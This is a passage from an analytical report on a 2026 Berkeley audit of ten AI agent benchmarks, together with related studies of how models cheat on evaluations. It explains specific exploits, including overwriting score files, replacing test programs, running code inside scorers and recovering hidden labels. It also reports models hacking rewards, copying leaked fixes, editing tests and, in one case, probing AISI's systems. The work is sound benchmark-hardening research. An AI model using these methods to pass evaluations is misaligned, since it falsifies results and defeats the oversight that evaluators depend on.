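| Grading | Unprotected LLM judge | Nothing separates the agent's text from the judge's instructions | The judge on WebArena |
| Grading | Loose text matching | The scorer accepts any reply that contains the right words | Lists of guesses on WebArena |
| Grading | Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer skips a check or gives a pass by default | The empty list of results on Terminal-Bench |
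| Result reporting | Trust in output the agent can shape | The scorer takes its verdict from a log, file or setting that the agent could have written | The results file on SWE-bench Pro |

The classes overlap. SWE-bench Pro lacked isolation because its results reader was in the agent's container, and it also trusted a file that the agent's code could write. But a scorer can have only one of these faults. OSWorld's scoring scripts ran outside the agent's virtual machine, but an agent could still get a false score by preparing false evidence on its own desktop.

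Whether a permission is excessive depends on the task. An agent doesn't need administrator rights to answer questions about a database, but it may need them to install a server.

It is unclear how many of these classes the April report used. Buntz's article mentions only a general failure of isolation. bettyguo lists eight "exploit families" and credits them to the Berkeley team, but they don't match the May paper's classes. For example, the list splits reachable answers into two families, one for answers on the agent's machine and one for answers online, and has no family for excessive permissions.

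The May paper has better evidence for two of the classes. It reprints BenchJack's instructions, which use FieldWorkArena as an example of a gap in scoring logic and CAR-bench as an example of an unprotected judge. The team audited neither benchmark in May, so both examples probably come from the April work. The FieldWorkArena example confirms that the benchmark checked only who had sent the last message. In the CAR-bench example, the agent aims its text at the judge that decides whether the agent followed the benchmark's policies.

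### The five benchmarks added in May

The May audit dropped FieldWorkArena, CAR-bench and GAIA and added five other benchmarks.

The exploit worked on one of AgentBench's five types of task, in which the agent works with a database. When the scorer received text that looked like a list of answers, it ran the text as code to convert it into a list. The team's agent submitted code that changed how the scorer compared answers, so that task and every later one of the same type passed. This accounts for the 300 of 903 tasks that the harness marked as solved.

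NetArena tests how well agents manage computer networks. In 5,000 of its 5,030 tasks, the agent writes a program and the scorer compares its output with that of a reference program. The scorer ran the agent's program inside its own process, where the program could replace the function that checks the result. With that function replaced, all 5,000 tasks passed. The designers had also published the questions with their answers, so an agent with access to the public repository could have copied the answers.

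On MLE-bench, the team's agent got perfect scores in 74 of 75 machine-learning competitions. The benchmark creates each hidden test set by randomly splitting off part of the competition's public data, but it uses a fixed random seed, so the split is the same every time. Anyone with the public data can therefore repeat the split and recover the labels. The harness restricted access to its own copy of the labels, but the agent could reconstruct them without it.

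SkillsBench tests how well agents use skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. Its tests ran in a container where the agent had administrator rights, a weakness similar to Terminal-Bench's. The exploit replaced the testing software and got 79 of 88 tasks marked as solved. That is 89.8%, although Wang and colleagues write that only AgentBench fell below 90%. The containers for the other nine tasks failed to load for technical reasons, so those tasks weren't necessarily more secure.

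FrontierSWE, from Proximal Labs, has 17 programming tasks of roughly 20 hours each. After the agent finishes, the scorer runs in the same cloud environment and writes the score to a file. The exploit put the top score in that file in advance and replaced the program that would have calculated the real one. All 17 tasks received the top score.

### Which class opened each benchmark

The paper names the main weakness of each benchmark in an overview and describes the exploits in an appendix. The two often disagree.

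| Benchmark | Tasks marked as solved in May | Class in the overview | Classes in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Trust in output | Trust in output, scoring logic |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | No isolation, trust in output | No isolation, trust in output, loose matching |
| Terminal-Bench | All (the paper gives both 89 and 241) | No isolation | No isolation, trust in output, loose matching |
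| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Answers within reach, loose matching | Answers within reach, no isolation, trust in output, unprotected judge |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Trust in output | Text run as code, trust in output, scoring logic |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | Text run as code | Text run as code, made worse by no isolation and excessive permissions |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | Text run as code | Text run as code |
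| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Answers within reach, scoring logic | Answers within reach, excessive permissions |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | No isolation | No isolation, excessive permissions; scoring logic and trust in output as fallbacks |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | No isolation, trust in output | No isolation, trust in output |

The settings-file exploit on SWE-bench Verified shows that one exploit can fit several classes. The overview puts it under trust in output, the appendix adds a gap in scoring logic, and a separate list of examples presents it as the standard case of no isolation. Each label is defensible, because the submission's code ran alongside the tests and changed their results, and the scorer accepted the log as accurate.

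Other differences are harder to defend. For MLE-bench, the overview lists a gap in scoring logic that the exploit didn't use. If a submission caused an error during scoring, the harness recorded no score, and later steps didn't treat the missing score as a failure. That is a real fault, but the agent beat the 74 competitions by reconstructing the labels. For WebArena, the overview lists loose text matching, although an agent that has read the reference answer doesn't need it. For AgentBench, the paper classes the same permission, control over the container software on the tester's computer, as no isolation in one place and as excessive permissions in another.

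The choice of label makes little difference to the ranking of the classes. In the overview, "no isolation" and "trust in output" each appear for four benchmarks, and no other class appears for more than two. In the appendix, counting fallbacks and aggravating factors, "trust in output" appears for seven and "no isolation" for six. Both sets of counts support the paper's conclusion that these two classes did the most damage, but the exact count for each class means little because it depends on the labels used.

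### Why the number of flaws says little about the hack rate

BenchJack's scan reported 219 distinct flaws, an average of about 22 per benchmark. Most fell into four classes: answers the agent could reach, agent-written text run as code, gaps in scoring logic, and misplaced trust in output. Wang and colleagues show the count for each class in a chart but don't give the figures in the text.

The Berkeley team lists seven of the ten benchmarks as giving agents unnecessary rights or network access. Five had reference answers that an agent could reach, five based their verdicts on output the agent could influence, and four ran the agent's text as code in the scorer. These counts are minimums because the list leaves out SkillsBench, where the agent also had administrator rights.

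Most flaws were either in one task's test, where they affected only that task, or in the shared harness, where they affected every task in the benchmark. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, forty flaws that each affect a different task can raise the hack rate to 8% at most, but one flaw in the harness can raise it to 100%. A benchmark with many flaws may therefore be more secure than one with few.

In two Terminal-Bench tasks, the tests ran agent-supplied text as code, and a few other tasks could expose the reference solution. Fixing all of these flaws would hardly have changed the result, because the agent could replace the download program in every task.

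Isolation failures were less common than some other flaws but more damaging, because they usually apply to a whole benchmark and an agent can exploit them without knowing anything about the task. Flaws in scoring logic and places where the scorer runs agent text as code were more common, but an agent usually has to exploit them case by case. NetArena and AgentBench are exceptions because the agent's code ran in a part of the scorer that many tasks shared.

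Counting the tasks that contain a flaw can also understate its reach. For example, a single OSWorld task let an agent run code on the scoring machine.

The auditor's severity grades are only a rough guide too. It gave the highest grades to harnesses running an agent's text as code and the lowest to unprotected judges and loose matching. On Terminal-Bench, it graded the main faults "high" rather than "critical", yet they made every task exploitable. The low grades for judges also rest on little evidence, since only one of the ten benchmarks, WebArena, had an LLM judge. On a benchmark where a judge decides every task, the same fault could affect all of them.

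### How harmless-looking faults combine

Excessive permissions were very common, but the overview doesn't name them as the main weakness of any benchmark. Wang and colleagues explain that such permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves and should be judged by what they make possible. Internet access, for example, may do no harm if there is nothing useful to find online.

On MLE-bench, an agent could download the original competition data, repeat the split that produced the test set, and submit the correct labels. Three design decisions combined to allow this, though each has a good reason and none reveals a label by itself. The designers used real competitions, whose original data are public. They fixed the random split, which gives every tester the same test set. They also left agents connected to the internet, which some agents need to reach the language model that controls them.

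FrontierSWE's score file is another example. It is normal for a scorer to write its result to a file and for an agent to write files in its own environment, but here the agent could write to the scorer's file, and the harness didn't check which program had produced the score. If the tests crashed before the scorer wrote its result, the agent's score stayed in the file. Several tasks also skipped their cheating checks when they found a marker file associated with the reference solution, and the agent could create that file itself.

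In other cases, an extra permission makes an existing fault more serious. AgentBench's scorer ran the agent's text as code, which was enough to change the scores. The container where this happened also had administrator rights and control over the container software on the tester's computer, neither of which the tasks needed. An agent could have used these permissions to take over that computer, though the team's exploit changed only the scores.

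A reviewer who grades each fault separately can miss such combinations. BenchJack is more likely to find them in its third stage, because it has to build one working exploit and can use any faults that help. But it needs only one working combination, so the ten exploits don't show how many others there are.

### Comparison with two other audits

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025, has 43 checks in three parts. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that the scorer passes a run if and only if the agent has done the task. The third part covers reporting, such as whether the designers disclose known faults and publish the score of an agent that does nothing.

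Most of the Berkeley classes have a counterpart in this checklist. Its items include keeping reference answers away from agents, making LLM judges resistant to manipulation and preventing agents from scoring by listing every possible answer. The checklist is also broader, because it covers faults that lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks, which reduced one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points.

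They had also found an exploit that worked on all of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace them without the password and score 100%. This earlier result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that theirs is the first quantitative study of how well benchmarks resist reward hacking.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. The Berkeley team later audited four of the same benchmarks and reached very different conclusions. Zhu and colleagues reported no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld, but BenchJack built exploits for all three. They also concluded that WebArena's agents couldn't reach the stored answers,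 but the May exploit opened them in the browser.

The benchmarks may have changed in the meantime, but the method probably explains more of the difference. The reviewers incorrectly answered the relevant checklist question about WebArena. They ran experiments to confirm faults they had already noticed, whereas BenchJack had to keep looking for a way to score. Wang and colleagues also turned their eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, which could fail in the same way if a reviewer doesn't think of using the browser to open files.

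*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of automated audit. The tool, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings, and asks it to find contradictions between them. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the scorer looked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

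BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories, one for each of these parts of a task, and divides those into 14 subcategories. Most of them describe faults that make a task impossible or penalise valid work. Even the environment category covers problems such as missing software and wrong file locations rather than isolation. A benchmark could therefore pass this audit and still be vulnerable to the Berkeley exploits, or resist those exploits but fail agents that work honestly.

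BenchGuard's findings are in some ways better supported than the 219 flaws. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the benchmark's developers confirmed 12 faults. Experts had independently identified 24 problems in 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Five language models together found 20 of them, and the best single model found 13. The Berkeley paper reports no comparable outside check of its full list of flaws.

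BenchGuard's results also show why such lists need checking. The five models reported 383 findings on the BIXBench tasks, and 272 didn't match any problem the experts had identified. Tu and colleagues reviewed these 272 and considered only 24 to be strong evidence of further faults. Several models had reported the same faults, so the 24 findings concerned only five tasks. BenchGuard's instructions say that two findings in one model's report count as one if a single repair would resolve both. The Berkeley paper doesn't explain how the team decided which of its 219 flaws were distinct.

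BenchGuard examines one task at a time, which suits it to finding contradictions between a task's instructions and its scoring script. But the most damaging faults in the Berkeley audit were in harness code shared by all of a benchmark's tasks. The two audits have no benchmark in common, and Tu and colleagues left web, desktop and code-repair benchmarks for future work.

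## What happened when the team repaired the benchmarks

In the May paper, Wang and colleagues tested how hard the flaws were to fix. They had a coding agent repair all ten benchmarks and then tried to exploit them again. In six of the ten, a new exploit worked on more than two-thirds of the tasks after one repair.

### One repair, two tests

Claude Code, which had run the audits, also made the repairs. For each benchmark, it received the working exploit and the list of flaws, then changed the code to block them.

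The team reran the old exploit on each repaired benchmark, and the exploit's hack rate usually fell to almost zero. They also had BenchJack audit the repaired code and try to build a new exploit.

Rerunning the old exploit is a weak test because the repairing agent had already seen it and could pass by blocking that exploit without fixing the underlying fault. The new audit matters more because an agent whose exploit stops working can look for another. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's models from malicious instructions in the material they read, warns against relying on fixed attacks for the same reason. An attacker who knows the defence will adapt to it, so testing only fixed attacks can make the defence look safer than it is.

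In an experiment from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, researchers moved the tests for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate container. When Claude Opus 5 was given publicly known exploits, the move reduced its attack success rate from 95.4% to 18.3%. But when the model could read the scorer's code and plan its own attack, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%.

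The table shows how many tasks BenchJack's new exploits got marked as solved in the Berkeley experiment.

| Benchmark | Hack rate before repair | Tasks marked as solved after one repair | Hack rate after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 52 of 812 | 6.4% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 29 of 369 | 7.9% |
| AgentBench | 33.2% | 135 of 903 | 15.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 171 of 731 | 23.4% |
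| NetArena | 99.4% | 3,487 of 5,030 | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
| SkillsBench | 89.8% | 79 of 88 | 89.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 228 of 241 | 94.6% |
| MLE-bench | 98.7% | 74 of 75 | 98.7% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 17 of 17 | 100% |

The repair more than halved the hack rate on WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. It did not change the total on SkillsBench, MLE-bench or FrontierSWE.

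On AgentBench, the old and new exploits worked on completely different tasks. The old one passed 300 database tasks until the repair stopped it. The new one passed 135 tasks in which the agent works with an operating system, where the first audit had found no way to score. The weakness in those tasks probably existed before the repair. If so, AgentBench's original hack rate should have been at least 48%, not 33%.

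The exploit's total on SkillsBench was unchanged because it missed nine tasks in each audit. In the first audit, the tasks' containers failed to load, but Wang and colleagues attribute the misses in the second to repairs to individual tasks. They don't say whether these were the same nine tasks.

The official FrontierSWE containers were unavailable for the second audit, so the harness used a minimal substitute that lacked most tasks' files. According to Wang and colleagues, this kept the repair from taking effect on several tasks, though the exploit also succeeded on tasks where the repair did run.

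### Where the scorer's evidence comes from

Wang and colleagues concluded that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the data the scorer reads comes from a different process, user account or container than the agent's. If it does, the agent can't simply rewrite the data, and closing one route to a false score may be enough. An agent that shares the scorer's environment can also alter any safeguard added there.

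The agent and the scorer still shared an environment on FrontierSWE, NetArena, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, where new exploits passed between 69% and 100% of the tasks. Claude Code's repair to Terminal-Bench, for example, put a secret code, different for each run, around the test output so that the scorer could recognise genuine output. Such a code can show that the output came from the right place but can't show that it is true, and the tests still ran on a computer where the agent had administrator rights.

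The two SWE-bench benchmarks make a useful comparison because they have similar tasks and had similar faults.

On SWE-bench Verified, the repaired harness rejected any submission containing the settings files that the old exploit relied on. The scorer accepted a pass only if the line in the log looked like a real test name, and no longer counted expected failures as passes. The harness also tied each saved report to its submission, which prevented planted reports. But the tests still ran in the same container as the submitted code, and the scorer still determined results from the log printed there. The new exploit passed 400 of the 500 tasks.

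The team repaired SWE-bench Pro by moving the program that reads the test output from the container to the tester's computer, where a submission couldn't overwrite it. The repaired harness also ignored any results file from inside the container, cut off the container's internet access and let the container write output only to a separate folder. The new exploit passed 171 of the 731 tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between 80% and 23% to the changes in Pro's structure, but the programming languages also played a part. All of Verified's tasks are in Python, while 465 of Pro's are in other languages, and the new exploit passed none of those. It passed 171 of Pro's 266 Python tasks, or 64%, which is still an improvement on 80% but a much smaller one. The zero for the other languages is partly due to the repair, which blocked the old method for Go projects. But the new exploit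 was designed for Python's test software, so its failure in other languages is little evidence of whether another method would have worked.

Pro also implements only part of the recommended design. The agent can no longer reach the program that reads the results, but those results still come from a container where submitted code runs.

MLE-bench shows that isolation isn't enough if the answers are available elsewhere. Claude Code's repair kept the hidden labels on the tester's computer, so Wang and colleagues count MLE-bench among the benchmarks with the right structure. But the new exploit got 74 of 75 competitions marked as solved, because agents could still work out the labels from public data.

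*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* has better evidence on the effect of isolation than the Berkeley comparison, which can't separate that effect from the other differences between ten benchmarks. In that paper, researchers repaired the same Terminal-Bench tasks with and without a separate container for the tests. Each version went through up to 15 rounds of attack and repair.

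| Claude Opus 5's attacks on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks | Before any repair | Repaired in a shared container | Repaired with a separate container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 82.0% | 5.2% |
| Success when the model could read the scorer's code | 99.3% | 92.8% | 63.1% |

The results support the Berkeley team's advice to separate the agent from the scorer, but 63.1% is still a high success rate. The rate depends heavily on which of the agent's files the harness copies to the scorer. It rose to 86.6% when the researchers didn't allow repairs to change which files the harness copies.

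An overlapping team had tried repairing only the tests a few months earlier. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected eight known exploits for Terminal-Bench from the Berkeley team's April report and a GitHub discussion. Their repairs reduced the exploits' success rate only from 50% to 39%. They also found that no change to the tests could fix one task, which requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, because inside the container this looks identical to ordinary deletion.

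### Three rounds of repair

The Berkeley team continued with WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. In each round, BenchJack looked for a new exploit and Claude Code repaired the benchmark to block it. After three rounds, all four had hack rates below 10%, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld.

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe this as a fall from near 100%, but AgentBench's rate started at 33%.

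The team also describes the four benchmarks as having no fatal design flaws, but it chose them because the first repair had worked best on them. The other six never went through three rounds. The team has good reasons to expect little improvement on most of those, but the experiment doesn't show it. NetArena, one of the six, had already fallen from 99% to 69% after one repair.

Three rounds may also be too few. In the Terminal-Bench experiment with a separate container, Claude Opus 5 with access to the scorer's code had a success rate of 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. The rate was still falling by then, though more slowly.

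### When the auditor finds nothing

A hack rate of zero means that BenchJack found no exploit, but one may still exist. OSWorld's scorer, for example, still has to take evidence from a desktop the agent controls. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues list OSWorld among the benchmarks they consider impossible to defend through code changes alone, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of zero after three rounds of such changes.

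Claude Code both audited and repaired the benchmarks in the experiment. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, it may miss that fault in both roles, and the fault could remain after any number of rounds. The team didn't have a different model attack the repaired benchmarks.

Zhong and colleagues tested repairs to KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small model, attack and repair the benchmark. In one version of the experiment, it couldn't read the scorer's code, and after two rounds it found no more exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the repaired scorer and succeeded in 61% of its attempts, the same rate as before the repairs.

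In another version, Gemini 3 Flash could read the scorer's code and reuse repairs from other tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 0%. BenchJack can also read the scorer's code, so its failure to find an exploit is better evidence that a repair worked than a failure by an attacker that can't. The evidence would be more convincing if a stronger model had also failed.

Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker's blind spots matter less if the attacker is from the same generation as the models being tested, because both will probably find the same tricks. But benchmarks often stay in use for longer than one generation of models. Developers were still using SWE-bench Verified more than two years after its release.

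### Repairs that reject honest work

A harness that fails every submission has a hack rate of zero, so a low rate is only an improvement if honest agents can still pass. Zhong and colleagues discovered this by accident on KernelBench, where they saved time by checking each repair only against the reference solution. The finished repairs stopped every attack in their tests, but also rejected every honest solution from two leading models. The repairs had blocked a standard method of loading custom programs that the reference solution did not use. After the researchers had a model relax two of the defences, 98% of one model's honest solutions and 92% of the other's passed, and the attacks still failed.

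On Terminal-Bench, the team had a language model try to solve each repaired task honestly, and discarded the repair if the model failed. Even so, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One repair to a statistics task rejected a valid approach because it differed from the reference solution.

The later experiment with separate containers used stricter checks. Each repair had to pass a review, accept a collection of known good solutions and let a model solve the task from scratch. Claude Opus 5 honestly solved 93.1% of the tasks before the repairs and 91.2% after repairs made with these checks. After repairs made without the checks, it solved 71.2%.

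Wang and colleagues don't report how honest agents scored on the repaired benchmarks, but at least two of the repairs would have lowered those agents' scores. On OSWorld, the repaired harness gives no marks for any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own machine, even if the agent does the task honestly. The team also doesn't report how many tasks this affects, so it is unclear how much of OSWorld's improvement comes from tasks that no agent can pass.

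The other case is on MLE-bench, which awards medals based on results from the original competitions. The repaired scorer awards gold only to scores strictly above the cut-off. In a competition to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, the cut-off is already a perfect score, so no agent can win gold. It is the only one of the 75 competitions that the new exploit didn't beat, and Wang and colleagues list the change among the repairs that worked.

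### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues want designers to use their checklist while building a benchmark and again afterwards. The checklist has 30 questions in seven groups. The examples below paraphrase some of them.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does the scorer run outside the agent's container or virtual machine? |
| Input handling | 4 | Does the harness check that the agent's output has the expected format before using it? |
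| LLM judges | 5 | Does the judge assess specific claims or actions instead of the whole record of the run? |
| Scoring | 5 | Do crashed tasks still count towards the total? |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Does every type of task go through a check of its content? |
| Permissions | 5 | Can the agent reach only the internet addresses the task requires? |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has someone tried to cheat the whole process, from set-up to scoring? |

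Wang and colleagues don't report a trial of the checklist, so it is unclear how many faults it would help designers find. The checklist doesn't rank its questions, although the repair experiments suggest that isolation matters far more than most of the other points. A designer could answer "yes" to 29 questions and still have a benchmark that an agent can exploit on every task.

For benchmarks where the agent and the scorer have to share an environment, one isolation question is whether the operating system's permissions prevent the agent from changing the scorer's files. Such permissions can help on some benchmarks, but not where the agent has full administrator rights, as on Terminal-Bench.

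The checklist covers reference answers stored among the agent's files, but not answers an agent could work out from public data, as on MLE-bench. The question about internet access comes closest to covering these, since an MLE-bench agent doesn't need to reach the website with the original competition data.

None of the 30 questions covers whether legitimate solutions still pass. Designers who tighten a scorer to satisfy the checklist would have to test that separately, preferably with several different correct solutions.

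## Whether models and leaderboard entries do this in practice

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Berkeley experiments don't show that leading models cheat in ordinary runs. Some of the exploits might also be hard for a model to devise. The evidence on cheating comes from other people's reports of real runs.

Such reports often mix three kinds of behaviour. A model may tamper with the tests or the scorer, or it may find a leaked answer and copy it. A developer may also build answers into the agent, and the model may then only be following its instructions.

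### Models that game the scorer

NIST reports that in January 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw models change tests or scoring code to raise their scores, often successfully. Wang and colleagues cite a June 2025 METR report in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of runs without being told to. The models' methods included inspecting a running program's internal state and replacing its functions. Wang and colleagues don't say which tasks the 30% figure covers, and rates differ greatly between benchmarks.

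The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found much lower rates when it searched its past evaluation records. It used a language model to flag suspicious runs, and people then checked every case of successful cheating. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, where each model tried 498 tasks once, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that wouldn't have worked as real repairs. In one, the model disabled a program check that was failing because of a bug. The reviewers found no such passes by the other four models.

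They found more on CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a particular known security flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially designed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer gave it credit. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks.

Some of the failed attempts came closer to the Berkeley exploits. Five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, which gained them nothing because the harness restores those files before scoring. One of the five, o3, also tried to make the tests use a newer version of the software that already included the bug fix. Methods of this kind included adding a settings file that Python loads automatically. The May exploit also relied on such a file, but used it to change the test results. So at least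 one leading model had tried something similar, unsuccessfully, without an auditor's help.

Models may cheat more when they can't do a task honestly. NIST's background page describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a pass was a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. Because the tasks couldn't be done honestly, this result doesn't show how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks.

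In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect these rates.

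### Models that look up the answer

In the incident that led to the Berkeley team's first exploit, a model copied answers rather than manipulating the scorer. According to Wang and colleagues, IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's history for the human fix. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, which is a minimum because the model might have solved some of those tasks by itself. The copied patches fixed the bugs, so the tests correctly passed them.

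CAISI found only a few cases in its records where models successfully looked up answers. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code and used it in its solution. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found solutions online in three cases and o3 in one. Scale AI had seen a larger effect on other benchmarks. According to NIST, blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks and their answers, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

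Lookups were far more common in a 2026 test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how a language model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model was shown what the agent had done but not whether it had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones in which the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and less often from the project's history.

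Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for installing software packages. The model's score fell 14 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tasks where it had retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of them without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

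Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells its own model and promotes its own benchmark. But its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, and Jain says Cursor doesn't consider the model's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score reliable.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a revised version of SWE-bench Pro and tested seven models on it. According to a summary on a blog for users of OpenAI's Codex, the researchers removed the project history, hid answer files, replaced identifying task numbers and blocked websites that host code. These changes lowered the score of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by more than 21 percentage points, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by less than one.

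| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Tested by | Usual set-up | Leaks closed | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | Jain | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zheng and colleagues | 78.8% | 57.3% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 50.0% | 49.1% | 0.9 |

Closing the leaks reduced GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 29 points to 8. Comparisons between models can therefore be badly wrong even if every tester uses the same harness, because only some models look for leaks. In the usual set-up, GLM-5.2 opened local answer files in 103 tasks and got answers from code-hosting sites in 49. According to the blog, Z.ai had reported that the model learned during training to read protected files and probe hidden tests, and had tried to suppress this behavior.

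Zheng and colleagues also corrected 102 of the 731 tasks (14%). Most of the corrected tasks had tests that were too narrow. The corrections raised GLM-5.2's score only to 59.5%, so faulty tasks don't explain much of its drop. OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks was higher, at about 30%, but Zheng and colleagues started from 119 reported problems rather than checking the whole benchmark.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later project history from their containers, but Cursor's copies predated that change. Removing the history doesn't stop an agent from finding the fix on the web.

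### Developers who supply the answers

In a notice about their leaderboard, Terminal-Bench's maintainers distinguish reward hacking by models from cheating by the developers who submit entries. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole, most often by finding a solution online. Developers cheat by changing the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent information about specific tasks.

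The notice describes four incidents. The company OpenBlock changed the time limits for its agent, OB-1, on the first version of the benchmark. It told the maintainers that it hadn't known this was cheating, and submitted new results. Separately, OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. The maintainers removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly.

QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests as part of its set-up. The company called this an accident caused by reusing code from its internal testing. The maintainers removed the entry but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

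The fourth incident is harder to classify. ForgeCode's agent begins by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The maintainers list this under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking and rescored those runs to zero. In their notice, the maintainers don't explain whether the developers intended the agent to look for solutions or the model did so on its own.

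Stronger isolation would do little against an agent that already contains the solutions, because the harness has to run the software its developers supply. A correct stored solution also passes tests in a separate container. The maintainers therefore began checking the entries themselves. Developers must submit full records of every passing run, and a reviewing agent checks them for reward hacking. Developers can challenge its findings, and the maintainers planned to publish the reviewing agent so that companies could check their runs before submitting.

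The four incidents show that some leaderboard results depended on answers or advantages that the benchmark was supposed to withhold. They don't establish the rate of cheating, because the notice doesn't compare them with the total number of entries.

### How much the rates vary

Successful cheating was also common in a test of hacking skills. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and reviewed all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, only one model never cheated. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions. Some models searched the web for published solutions, while others read the answers from the evaluation software.

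Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's finding of cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench records. However, the 37.1% is a share of passes, while the 0.3% is a share of all records. Successful cheating made up about 15% of all attempts in the newer test, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure, but the models, tasks and detection methods also differed.

Telling the models not to cheat helped, but didn't stop them. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

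The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found attempts to cheat in every model it checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers cybersecurity tasks in which nobody had prompted the models to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat, successfully or not, in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews runs by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

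In one case, a setup error by AISI made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage, but said the attempt might have succeeded against less secure systems.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. In Jain's tests, closing the leaks on SWE-bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point but lowered the newer Opus 4.8's by 14 points. GPT models showed no similar increase. AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the difference between models to how companies train them.

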